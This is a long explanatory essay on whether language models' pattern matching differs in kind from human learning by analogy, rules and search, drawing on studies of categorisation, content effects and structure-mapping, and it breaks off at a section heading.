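# Does pattern matching over training data differ in kind from human learning by analogy and search?

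## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further on particular tasks. Current models write working software and answer university-level questions in science and mathematics, but researchers disagree about how they do it. In the everyday version of this disagreement, a critic says that a model solved a problem only by matching a pattern in its training data, whereas a person would have worked it out by analogy with something familiar or by trying possible steps. A defender replies that people match patterns too, especially beginners.

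Versions of this exchange go back at least to 2019. In an essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a machine learning researcher who called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander thought the description also fitted the researcher's mother and was tempted to say so, but he held back.

Both sides have since argued more carefully. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that models reproduce statistical regularities in their data, without guaranteeing that the results are logically consistent. A study of OpenAI's GPT models, publicised by the University of Amsterdam (2025), reached a similar conclusion because the models did well on standard analogy problems but worse on altered ones. By contrast, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, regard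 pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence rather than a rival to it. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rejects the choice between real thinking and rote memory. In remarks summarised by The Decoder, he points out that people catch a ball by using learned rules of thumb, without solving the physics.

"Pattern matching" has no fixed meaning in these arguments. Højer contrasts it with using logical rules, while Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas apply it to everything from reading a blurred word to recovering the sense of a legal text. If the term covers both remembering an answer and recognising the form of a problem, the defender's reply is almost certainly true but not very informative. An answer therefore has to define its terms and specify how a model acquires its abilities.

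### How a language model is trained

Developers start by cutting a very large collection of text into tokens (words or parts of words). The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to make that token slightly more probable.

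The usual measure of error at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains "3x + 5 = 20, so x = 5". If the network gives the final 5 a probability of 0.1, the error at that point is about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.9, the error is about 0.1.

A network could lower the error either by storing the line or by learning to do the algebra, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two. Storage helps only when the same line recurs, while the algebra would help with every equation of that form, so a network that can solve equations has some advantage on a large and varied collection of text. Højer is right that nothing in the training objective enforces logical consistency. But the objective also doesn't specify how a trained network reaches a low error, which has to be found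 out by other means.

After this first stage, developers train the model on narrower material, such as example answers and tasks with checkable results. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing at the time of use. "Reasoning" models, which Quanta Magazine (2026) dates from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, use both. Such a model writes intermediate text and takes it back in as input before answering. The phrase "patterns in the training data" describes these systems less well than it described GPT-2, because they were also shaped by their own graded attempts, which no person wrote.

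Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. As a result, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a system that works through a difficult request today has to work it out again if the same request arrives tomorrow. By contrast, a pupil who struggles through an equation usually remembers something of it the next day.

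A model with fixed weights can still learn from the text it is given. If a user includes a few solved examples in a request, the model can often continue in the same manner. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe a text adventure game called *The Gostak*, whose author replaced most of the English vocabulary with invented words. When asked to define the words without web access, models did as badly as people do. After playing for a while without human help, the models began to converge on roughly correct meanings. A model keeps what it learns this way only while the text remains available to it.

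Developers can extend that span by saving notes outside the network. The system in *Learning on the Job* turns each episode into written rules and looks them up later. Its success rate rose as the rules accumulated, and a different model could also benefit from them. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a first attempt at letting a model change itself. In work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That was the best of a small number of sessions, each starting from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Still, the result suggests that fixed weights reflect how companies currently run these systems and may not be a permanent limit on neural networks.

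### One equation, solved five ways

The equation 3x + 5 = 20 has the solution x = 5. Several quite different processes produce this solution, although one tempting process fails to find it.

Retrieval is producing an answer or procedure that was already stored, with little or no change, as when a pupil remembers the answer to an exercise they did yesterday. Memorisation is closely related. A model's success on an item rests on memorisation if it depends on that item having been in the training data.

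Another pupil has never seen this equation but remembers that the answer to 3x + 5 = 17 was 4. The two equations look nearly identical, so the pupil writes 4, which is wrong because putting 4 into the new equation gives 17. This is pattern matching, in the sense of responding to a new case according to its similarity to earlier ones, and here the similarity was in appearance.

Problems can also be alike in structure, meaning the relations that determine the solution, rather than in surface features such as the wording and the particular objects. A pupil who sees that 3x + 5 = 20 has the form ax + b = c can use the stored solution x = (c − b)/a, which gives (20 − 5)/3 = 5. A stored solution pattern with open places like these is a schema. Filling in a schema is also pattern matching, and it includes some retrieval, because the formula comes from memory and only the numbers are new. The critic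 and the defender most easily misunderstand each other here, because "you only matched a pattern" describes the pupil who wrote 4 and the pupil who used the formula equally well.

A fourth pupil has no formula and thinks of a pair of scales. The left pan holds three sealed bags of equal weight and five one-gram weights, the right pan holds twenty one-gram weights, and the pans are level. Taking five weights from each side keeps them level and leaves three bags against fifteen grams, so each bag weighs five grams. The pupil is reasoning by analogy, which means applying relations from a known case to a new one whose objects may look quite different. Here the pupil carries over the rule that equal changes to both sides preserve the balance, even though bags and weights do not resemble symbols on a page.

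The remaining method is search, which means trying possible steps and keeping or dropping them according to a test of progress. It needs neither a formula nor a comparison. The pupil tries x = 1, which gives 8. Then 2 gives 11, 3 gives 14, 4 gives 17 and 5 gives 20, so the pupil stops. Search can be more or less intelligent. A pupil who notices after the first attempt that the result is 12 short, and that each further step adds 3, can skip ahead four steps to 5, using much of the same reasoning as the algebra.

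Generalisation is a result, not a sixth method. A system generalises when it correctly handles cases it did not learn from. For example, there are 8,000 equations ax + b = c in which a, b and the solution are whole numbers from 1 to 20. A system that memorises the answers needs 8,000 entries and cannot solve equations outside that range. The formula x = (c − b)/a takes one line and solves those too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) builds a general account of understanding on this contrast. For Freeborn, a system understands something to the extent that it has an internal model that captures real regularities more compactly than a list would and supports reliable predictions from them. Understanding is then a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale and most real systems somewhere between the bottom and the top.

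### What happens when the problem changes

All the methods that yield 5 look the same to someone who sees only the answer. They come apart once the equation changes.

| Method | 7x + 2 = 23 | 3x + 20 = 5 | 3x + 5 = x + 11 | x³ + 5 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the stored answer | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Copying from a lookalike | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Filling ax + b = c | 3 | −5 | needs rearranging first | fails |
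| Scales and weights | 3 | breaks down | 3 | first step only |
| Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on | 3 | never arrives | 3 | 3 |

Changing only the numbers, as in 7x + 2 = 23, defeats recall and copying, unless the new equation is also in memory. The other methods survive that change but fail on different kinds of equation. The formula can handle a negative solution, but the scales cannot, because no ordinary bag weighs less than nothing. Counting upwards from 1 also fails, because each attempt moves further from the target. With x on both sides, the scales work better than the formula, because the pupil can remove a bag from each pan and carry on. When a cube appears, simple trial still works, because the pupil only has to be able to check a candidate. So a solver can generalise well to one kind of change and badly to another, and where it fails is a clue to the method it used.

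Changes of wording test whether someone follows the relations in a problem or its surface details. Suppose a taxi charges 5 euros to start and 3 euros a kilometre, and a ride costs 20 euros. The relations are the same as in the original equation, so anyone who sees that the starting charge plays the part of b can use the formula. Now suppose there is no starting charge, a voucher takes 5 euros off, and the passenger pays 20 euros. The story still has a taxi and the numbers 3, 5 and 20, but the equation is now 3x − 5 = 20. The distance is about 8.3 kilometres, but someone guided by the surface details will answer 5 again.

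Højer turns the first kind of rewording into a measure. Write κ(· | x) for the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after a text x, and let t be a change to the text that leaves its logic intact. The model is stable under such changes if, for every t,

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

where V is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and ε is a small number. If a model gave the answer 5 a probability of 0.95 for the bare equation and 0.80 for the taxi ride, the distance would be at least 0.15. A solver that works purely on structure would show no gap at all. Philosophers and psychologists have a related term, role-filler independence, for treating a relation in the same way whatever objects fill its places. In an example from Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*,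 someone who stands south of Chicago and turns around is still south of Chicago, and the same should hold if a painting takes the place of the city.

### Three readings of "differs in kind"

A difference in kind is one that no change in the amount of data, memory or computing would remove. The claim that models differ in kind from people can still be about which problems they can solve, how they solve them, or what experience they need in order to learn.

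The first claim, about the range of soluble problems, is that people can solve some problems that a pattern matcher never could, however large it became. This is clearly true of a system that only recalls answers, because any finite list leaves out infinitely many linear equations, and a pupil with the formula can solve any of them, given time and paper. Whether it is true of a language model depends on whether the model only recalls answers, which is the point in dispute.

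On the process reading, two solvers may get the same problems right and still differ in kind. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast people with a calculator. A calculator uses the same method of adding whatever the values, so one that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, whereas human arithmetic is slow and depends on familiar patterns. More practice would make a person's arithmetic faster but presumably wouldn't give them a calculator's procedure.

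Process is also the hardest of these to establish. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function from a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and takes this to illustrate why models do not reason. The description is accurate, but it fits equally well a small program that reads an equation of the form ax + b = c and prints (c − b)/a, with all the probability on one answer, so it cannot by itself distinguish pattern matching from algebra. Behaviour is limited as evidence too. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that inconsistent answers may come from a system that has the right abstract representation but sometimes fails to use it, and that consistent answers may come from a system that is sensitive to content throughout.

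The amount of experience a learner needs is a separate matter. Two learners may arrive at the same formula, one after five worked examples and the other after five thousand. This is often only a difference of amount. It would be a difference in kind if the slower learner still needed far more examples however much memory and computing power it had, because something in the way it learns would then be the cause.

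One can consistently accept a difference on one of these readings and deny it on another. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider the process in models to be a very human one, but note that models train on vastly more language than any individual meets and can decode nonsense texts that human readers cannot. A critic can instead grant that models solve the same problems as people, or more of them, but hold that the process has little in common with human thought. Studdiford and Lupyan's results show that accuracy and similarity to human answers can diverge. On questions about everyday cause and effect, the models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were right more often than the human participants, yet their answers followed the human pattern less closely than those of a weaker model. The claims "models are now better than people" and "models make human mistakes" therefore each address only one reading.

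### What depends on the answer

The answer matters in practice because it affects how far success on familiar problems justifies trust on unfamiliar ones. An examiner might set a hundred equations of the form ax + b = c and receive a hundred correct answers. If the candidate used the formula, the examiner can rely on it for every equation of that form, but not for equations with cubed terms. A candidate who recalled the answers gives the examiner no basis for predicting the next one. The score is the same in both cases, so the examiner needs to find out how the candidate got the answers or set different questions.

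Freeborn warns that deep learning systems may fail badly in new settings if their predictions hold only close to the training data, and high-stakes decisions increasingly rely on these systems. If they have captured real regularities, wider use is easier to defend. The answer also bears on whether developers should keep enlarging the present kind of network or add explicit representations of cause and effect.

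There is already evidence that scores and usefulness diverge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also calls abilities "jagged", because systems that excel on difficult tests fail at some basic tasks and have trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Neither observation proves that the systems retrieve their answers, since someone who had learned a method could also fail in an unfamiliar setting. But both weaken the case for interpreting a model's exam score the way examiners routinely interpret a person's. A medical student can memorise only so many practice questions, so a good mark on a licensing exam is fair evidence of more general ability. A model that passes the same exam may have met the questions, or close variants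 of them, during training, and examiners cannot tell from the mark alone whether it did.

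## The argument that people also learn by pattern matching

People who reply that humans match patterns too seldom spell out what should follow from it. In full, the argument is:

1. Language models solve problems by matching patterns.
2. People solve problems by matching patterns.
3. The matching in models and the matching in people are alike in the respects that matter.
4. So the way models solve problems does not differ in kind from the way people do.

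The conclusion concerns only the process, not the range of problems solved or the experience needed.

The claim that people learn by pattern matching could mean that they sometimes match patterns or that they do nothing else. The weaker claim is enough to answer a critic who infers that a model can't be reasoning because it matches patterns, since the same inference would show that people don't reason either. But it doesn't rule out a difference in kind, which could exist if people also follow rules or search and models do neither.

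### Matching in language models

Critics who say that a model "just" matches patterns can mean different things. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several versions of the claim, including that models rephrase material from the web and that they retrieve things from a huge look-up table. A look-up table returns only what someone has put into it, so a fair test of that version is whether a model can produce a text that nobody has written before.

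Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas made such texts by replacing most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with invented strings. They kept the word order, endings such as -ing and -ed, and many small words such as "the" and "with". No rule connected an invented word with the word it replaced. Given a whole passage like this, a model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The unpublished original had "a second chair".

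They also tried a sports article from ESPN on the day it appeared, so it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and was getting a one-year deal for $12 million. The figures had not been replaced, and they point to American football, which narrows down what the invented words could mean. But the model named the wrong teams and wrote that the player had been put on waivers, when the original said he had been underpaid. In another case, OpenAI's o3 translated a question about Dutch bacon as a question about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked beef was safe to eat.

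A look-up table could not easily produce these results. The model must have used the structure of the sentences together with general knowledge of football contracts or Dutch groceries. But the evidence is limited because the paper discusses a few examples in detail and leaves the full results for later. Filling in missing words is also close to what language models are trained to do, so success here may not extend to other kinds of problem.

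Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises a critical response by Salvaggio, who holds that models transform text rather than write it, and that the human-written prompt determines the quality of the response. A person did write the sentences whose structure the model used. But a scholar reading a damaged manuscript also relies on clues that somebody else left, so this reliance doesn't distinguish the model from a human reader.

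The claim that models succeed by matching is therefore plausible, provided that matching includes likeness in structure as well as in appearance.

### Exemplar models of human categorisation

Psychologists have precise models of how people might match new cases to old ones when they categorise, or decide what sort of thing something is. In a prototype model, a person stores one ideal member of each category, often an average of the members they have met. In an exemplar model, the person stores the individual members and compares a new item with all of them.

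Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, give the standard formulas. The distance between two items is the sum of their differences on each feature, weighted by how much attention the person pays to that feature:

d = Σ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|

Here xₘ and yₘ are the values of the two items on feature m, and wₘ is the attention weight. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

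s = exp(−c·d)

The number c expresses how sharply the person discriminates between items. To get the probability that the person puts an item in category A, add up its similarities to the stored members of A and divide by its summed similarity to the members of both categories:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Suppose a walker finds an unfamiliar berry and remembers two edible kinds and two poisonous kinds. The new berry lies at distances 1 and 2 from the edible kinds and at distances 2 and 3 from the poisonous ones. With c = 1, its similarities to the edible kinds are 0.368 and 0.135, for a total of 0.503. Its similarities to the poisonous kinds are 0.135 and 0.050, for a total of 0.185. The probability that the walker calls it edible is 0.503 / 0.688, or about 0.73. The nearest edible kind supplies almost three quarters of the similarity to its category, so close examples count for much more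 than distant ones. With c = 3, the walker draws finer distinctions and the probability rises to 0.95. With c = 0, all the berries seem equally similar and the probability drops to 0.5.

This calculation contains no rule about berries, yet it gives an answer for a berry the walker has never seen. A system can therefore store only examples and still generalise. But it cannot choose its own features. If the features are colour and shape, the model matches by appearance. If someone added a feature such as "has the form ax + b = c", the same formula would match by structure, but it wouldn't explain how a person comes to notice that feature.

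Exceptions provide the main evidence that people store individual examples. Hutchinson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Devraj and others in which participants sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories. Most words in one category resembled "gafuzi" and most in the other resembled "livamo", but an exception such as "livazo" could belong with the "gafuzi" words. A prototype model cannot classify both the ordinary words and the exceptions correctly, because an exception is closer to the wrong prototype. When all the words appeared equally often, people's accuracy on the exceptions improved with practice, as an exemplar model allows. But a model combining prototypes and exemplars could fit the results as well as Hutchinson and colleagues' preferred model, in which people store only exemplars and gradually forget them, so a good fit to people's choices doesn't by itself show what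 they have stored.

### When examples override a rule

In 1991, Allen and Brooks tested whether people fall back on examples only because they lack a rule. They gave participants a rule that always worked for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers, a design described by Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. After practising on eight animals, the participants saw eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except that spots had been added or removed.

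The change put only some twins in a different category from their practice animals. For example, a practice animal with six legs, a round body and no spots has one of the three features, so it is a Digger. Its spotted twin has two, so it is a Builder. Someone who applied the rule would have no reason to find these misleading twins harder, but Allen and Brooks's participants were slower or less accurate on them.

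Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that the misleading twins were also harder to classify by the rule itself. A participant who checked legs, body and spots in that order could always classify a helpful twin after two features, but always needed the third for a misleading one. The easiest animals, which had all three features or none, appeared only among the helpful twins. When they corrected for both problems in an experiment with 24 students, the effect disappeared. It returned in a second experiment where the new animals looked more like their twins. A null result from 24 people is weak evidence that there was no effect, but together the two experiments suggest that old examples interfere with a rule mainly when the resemblance is close.

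The rule itself may have encouraged comparison, because requiring a certain number of features out of a list amounts to measuring likeness to an ideal member, as Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) point out in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*. They therefore used rules that named particular features, such as an upside-down triangle at the side of a shape, and varied the similarity to earlier shapes only in details that didn't matter. With a one-feature rule, similarity had no consistent effect. With a rule that required three features, participants made 61 errors on qualifying shapes that looked unfamiliar and 46 on those that looked familiar. They were also slower on the unfamiliar ones, taking 1,276 milliseconds against 1,166 in the first block of trials and 939 against 902 in the last. Earlier examples therefore still influenced participants, but only when the rule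 took some work to apply.

Similarly, how well people solve a logic puzzle can depend on its subject matter. Psychologists call this a content effect. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They need to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but they choose the 3 far more often than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. If the cards instead stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more participants correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, even though the logical structure is the same.

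Education doesn't remove the difficulty. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite earlier work in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. In their own experiments, people and models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the evidence was only marginal for two of the five models. People and models were also more willing to call an argument valid if they would expect its conclusion to be true. On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were accurate and the content made little difference. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform. The results for people still fit Hahn's, in that familiar material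 has more influence when the reasoning is harder.

People can know a simple rule and still misapply it. According to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, nearly all the adults tested could define an even number, yet they often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. This is probably because 798 has two odd digits and looks less like a typical even number than 400 does.

### Evidence that people use rules

None of this shows that people only match examples. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude in a review of how people generalise that people use simple rules and abstract rules as well as similarity. They rely partly on a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, in which infants as young as seven months heard sequences of syllables that shared a pattern, such as ABA, where the first and last syllables are the same. The infants then recognised the pattern in sequences of new syllables.

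This result is hard to explain with an exemplar model that compares the sounds themselves. If "la-mi-la" and "la-mi-mi" are both made of new syllables, neither sounds more like the training sequences than the other. The first shares with them a relation between its syllables. A defender of pattern matching can reply that "same, different, same" is also a pattern, and in a broad sense it is. But a learner who treats that relation the same way whatever the syllables are is doing what rule theorists mean by following a rule.

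The evidence from adults is more mixed. In experiments on artificial grammars, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. Redington and Chater report that people still do better than chance when the new strings use different letters, although slightly worse than with the original letters. This small drop suggests that people learn both what the strings look like and some abstract rules, since learning only the first should reduce their performance to chance and learning only the second should leave it unchanged.

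People may even rely on rules too much. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues, who trained humans and rats to sort images. One set of categories depended on a single dimension, and the other required combining two. Humans and rats learned both equally well. On new images, the rats did about as well with either set, but the humans did much worse when they had to combine dimensions. Thalmann and Schulz take this as a sign that people look for a simple rule even where there isn't one. If people only compared new cases with old ones, it would be odd for rats to outdo them here.

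The balance also changes with practice. In laboratory tasks, people tend to start with a simple rule and rely more on stored examples as they see the same items repeatedly. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, describe a similar transition, in which people first compute an answer and later retrieve it. The pattern in these tasks is the reverse of the usual claim that novices depend more on examples. However, these experiments often give participants a rule or make one easy to find, and a person learning to program is in a different position.

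There is good evidence that people match patterns. The claim that they do nothing else fits poorly with the infant and rat studies, unless "pattern" is defined broadly enough to include rules.

### The same mistakes in people and models

The remaining premise is that the two kinds of matching are alike. Studdiford and Lupyan tested it by asking people and models the same everyday questions. Each question described a short scene with a gap and asked which of two ways to fill it was more likely. The 433 questions fell into 11 categories and covered such things as whether an object gets wet, moves, or ends up behind somebody who turns around. The study tested 46 models and 142 online participants, each of whom answered 55 questions.

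People had an accuracy of 0.71, where guessing would give 0.50. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, followed the human pattern of answers most closely, although its accuracy was only 0.61. Across the categories and the two ways of framing each question, its average preference for the correct answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, so the model mostly did badly on the types of question that people found hard.

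Some of the clearest evidence comes from pairs of questions that differ in a single word. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models agree that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, the better answer is "colder", but both tend to miss it. In a follow-up set, 79% of people answered correctly that coffee on the table gets colder, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. The same laws of cooling apply to both, but stew is the sort of thing people heat on a stove.

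It is hard to believe that 99% of adults think a stove warms a pot on the table. They may instead have read the sentence as part of a sensible story. Speakers don't usually mention that somebody turned on a stove unless it matters, so a reader may suppose that the stew is about to go on it. Assuming that every action in a story has a purpose could also explain why participants were more accurate on scenes in which an action changed an object's state (0.92) than on scenes in which the action left it unchanged (0.79).

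This objection weakens the claim that people reasoned badly, but a general expectation of relevance can't explain why their answers differed between the coffee and the stew, since the stove is equally irrelevant to both. Accuracy on compass directions also varied with the object. After somebody turned around, people were right 64% of the time about the direction of distant places such as cities, and 58% of the time about nearby objects such as paintings. If readers filled in a plausible scene from the words, and different words evoked different scenes, then they were relying on similarity to familiar situations. That is pattern matching in how they interpreted the questions, though it may not be a flaw in their understanding of heat or direction.

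Alternatively, participants may have known better and made careless mistakes. Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A person who understands multiplication may still get 17 × 24 wrong when tired. People often treat human errors as slips in performance but treat the same errors in a model as proof that it lacks the competence.

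Studdiford and Lupyan therefore repeated the test with a second group, which had 70 people according to their results section and 49 according to their methods. Participants who got a question wrong saw it again later in the session and then had to justify their answer. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60, and the researchers estimated that people were 3.84 times as likely to make a mistake if they had made it before. Some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Random slips would not recur so consistently. But a consistent mistake doesn't prove a lack of competence either, since some adults can define an even number and still misjudge 798. The same caution should apply when models make consistent mistakes.

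### Whether the same process produces them

Similar errors can have different causes. The pupil who wrote 4 for 3x + 5 = 20 had copied from a similar equation, but another might misread the 20 as 17 and do the algebra correctly. Thalmann and Schulz give an example from image recognition, where a network may identify cows by the green background they usually appear against. Its answers could match a person's on most photographs even though it has learned nothing about the shape of a cow.

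Studdiford and Lupyan examined the attention heads inside models to find out what produces the human-like answers. Most language models process text in a stack of layers, each with multiple heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and combines information from them, taking the most from those with the largest weights. When the text reaches "The soup gets", one head might bring forward information about "table" and another about "stove". Later layers use this information to predict the next token.

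The researchers sorted the heads by altering sentences in two ways. In "The painting is North of Ali", changing "North" to "South" changes the correct answer to the question that follows, while changing "painting" to "mountain" doesn't. They ran a model on the original sentence again, but replaced the output of one head with its output for an altered sentence. Write LD for the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The effect of the replacement is then

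Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with one head replaced).

Heads counted as content-sensitive if their effect came mainly from changes like "painting" to "mountain", and as abstraction-sensitive if it came mainly from changes like "North" to "South". Gemma 4 12B had heads of both kinds, so it represented more than surface content.

The researchers then disabled heads by setting their output to zero. Disabling even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect, smaller even than disabling heads at random. The result also held when they combined 15 models. They conclude that models resemble people because of pattern matching.

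This is better evidence than a list of shared errors because it comes from changing the process and seeing what happens. But content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can disturb everything that later layers compute. Disabling them also reduced accuracy more than disabling abstraction-sensitive heads did, so the model may have become less like people partly because it became worse in general. Disabling random heads in the same layers for comparison would help separate the two explanations. In the undamaged model, the activity of content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy on held-out questions better than the activity of abstraction-sensitive heads did, but the advantage was small after controlling for question type and word frequency.

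The experiment shows what makes certain models answer like people. Nobody performed a similar intervention on the human participants, so applying the result to how people think still relies on the similarity between their answers and the models' answers.

That resemblance may also come from the training text, which people wrote. If people judge a stew differently from a coffee, their writing may carry traces of the habit, and a model trained on it could acquire the habit without sharing the process behind it. Lampinen's group wrote new problems to avoid any the models might have seen, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that models still predicted human accuracy after they controlled for how common the word sequences were. So the models were not merely repeating particular mistakes, but they may still have inherited a general tendency. If so, their agreement with people is much weaker evidence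 of a shared process than agreement between two systems that had learned separately.

The term "pattern matching" is so broad that its meaning can change between premises. The exemplar formula compares lists of features, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan extend matching to knowledge "at various levels of abstraction", which could include following a rule. They have a reasonable answer, which is that their account predicts irrelevant content should affect people's answers, as it shouldn't if people use a fully abstract model of the situation. The evidence favours matching in this narrower sense for everyday reasoning, but this sense doesn't cover the infants who recognised ABA in unfamiliar syllables.

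### Better models and second thoughts

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outscored people, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.87, but resembled them less because they avoided many common human mistakes. An argument from shared errors therefore applies best to weaker systems and becomes less relevant as models improve. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the two models may have learned, perhaps in their later training, to form abstractions better suited to the task without giving up pattern matching, though they acknowledge that they could not inspect how the models did it.

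DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat. It wrote more intermediate text on the questions that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for question type. The same questions seem to have been harder for both, although the model answered more of them correctly than people did.

People can also reconsider. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who misjudges where the painting is can step back and see the mistake, and they don't deny that people can represent a situation abstractly. Time seems to help. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, participants who spent longer on the Wason task did better, mainly with realistic rules. But people don't always use this ability, and in the retest they often gave the same wrong answer when they looked at a question again.

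Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas attribute careful reasoning to the tools people use. Number systems, diagrams, mathematical notation and language let a mind that works by matching handle larger and more abstract patterns. Someone doing long division on paper may recall each small product, while the written procedure keeps the steps in order. This explains how people with unreliable arithmetic can do reliable mathematics. The explanation also partly supports the critic, because the procedure works the same way whatever the digits are, and a person who can learn and follow it is doing more than comparing a new problem with old ones.

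It is less clear whether this separates people from models, because a reasoning model's later text can also correct its earlier text. Any difference may be in how often people and models recognise without a prompt that a quick answer needs checking, which Studdiford and Lupyan did not measure.

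## How analogy differs from surface similarity

One pupil solved 3x + 5 = 20 by thinking of a pair of scales, while another got it wrong by copying the answer to an equation that looked almost identical. Both relied on the problem's resemblance to something familiar, so a defender of language models could say that analogy is just another kind of pattern matching. Whether that is right depends on what kind of resemblance an analogy needs and how people notice it.

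### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy does not get better as two things share more features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The analogy is equally good whether or not they are both cylinders or the same size. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 is much closer to 2 than to 200. A formula that adds up differences between features, as exemplar models do, would favour the first analogy.

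Gentner separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x), while a relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]. Another star system is literally similar to ours if it shares both attributes and relations with it. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares only attributes with it, which Gentner calls a mere appearance match. An atom is analogous to the solar system because electrons revolve around a nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, although the nucleus isn't yellow or hot.

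In her later entry on analogy for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gentner divides the use of an old case into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. Her 1983 example "heat is like water" shows how they work. Someone wondering how a warm house loses heat in winter might remember a vessel of water that leaked. This is retrieval, and it gives the person two sets of facts to compare.

| Vessel of water | Warm house |
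|---|---|
| WET(water) | no counterpart |
| ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel) | ON-TOP-OF(roof, house) |
| CONTAIN(vessel, water) | CONTAIN(house, heat) |
| CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel)} | not yet known |

Mapping starts with the relations that both sides share. Matching CONTAIN with CONTAIN pairs the vessel with the house and the water with the heat. Matching ON-TOP-OF pairs the lid with the roof and again the vessel with the house, so the two matches agree and each object has exactly one partner. The mapping leaves out WET, so it does not imply that heat is wet.

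The fact about the lid stands alone, whereas CONTAIN also appears inside a statement about what causes a leak. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system like this one. Replacing each object in the causal statement with its partner gives

CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(house), CONTAIN(house, heat)], FLOW-FROM(heat, house)}.

In words, if a warm house has a hole in it, heat will flow out. PUNCTURE has only one argument, so it is an attribute by Gentner's definition, but the analogy still carries it over because the causal statement contains it.

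The person still has to evaluate the result, because an analogy can also produce false conclusions. For example, water doesn't leak through a hole above the waterline. Someone who applied this to heat in a house might decide that a gap in the roof is harmless, but warm air rises and escapes through it.

Systematicity also explains why an analogy leaves out some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Mass, unlike temperature, belongs to the same system of relations as attraction and orbit. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

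### How a computer finds the mapping

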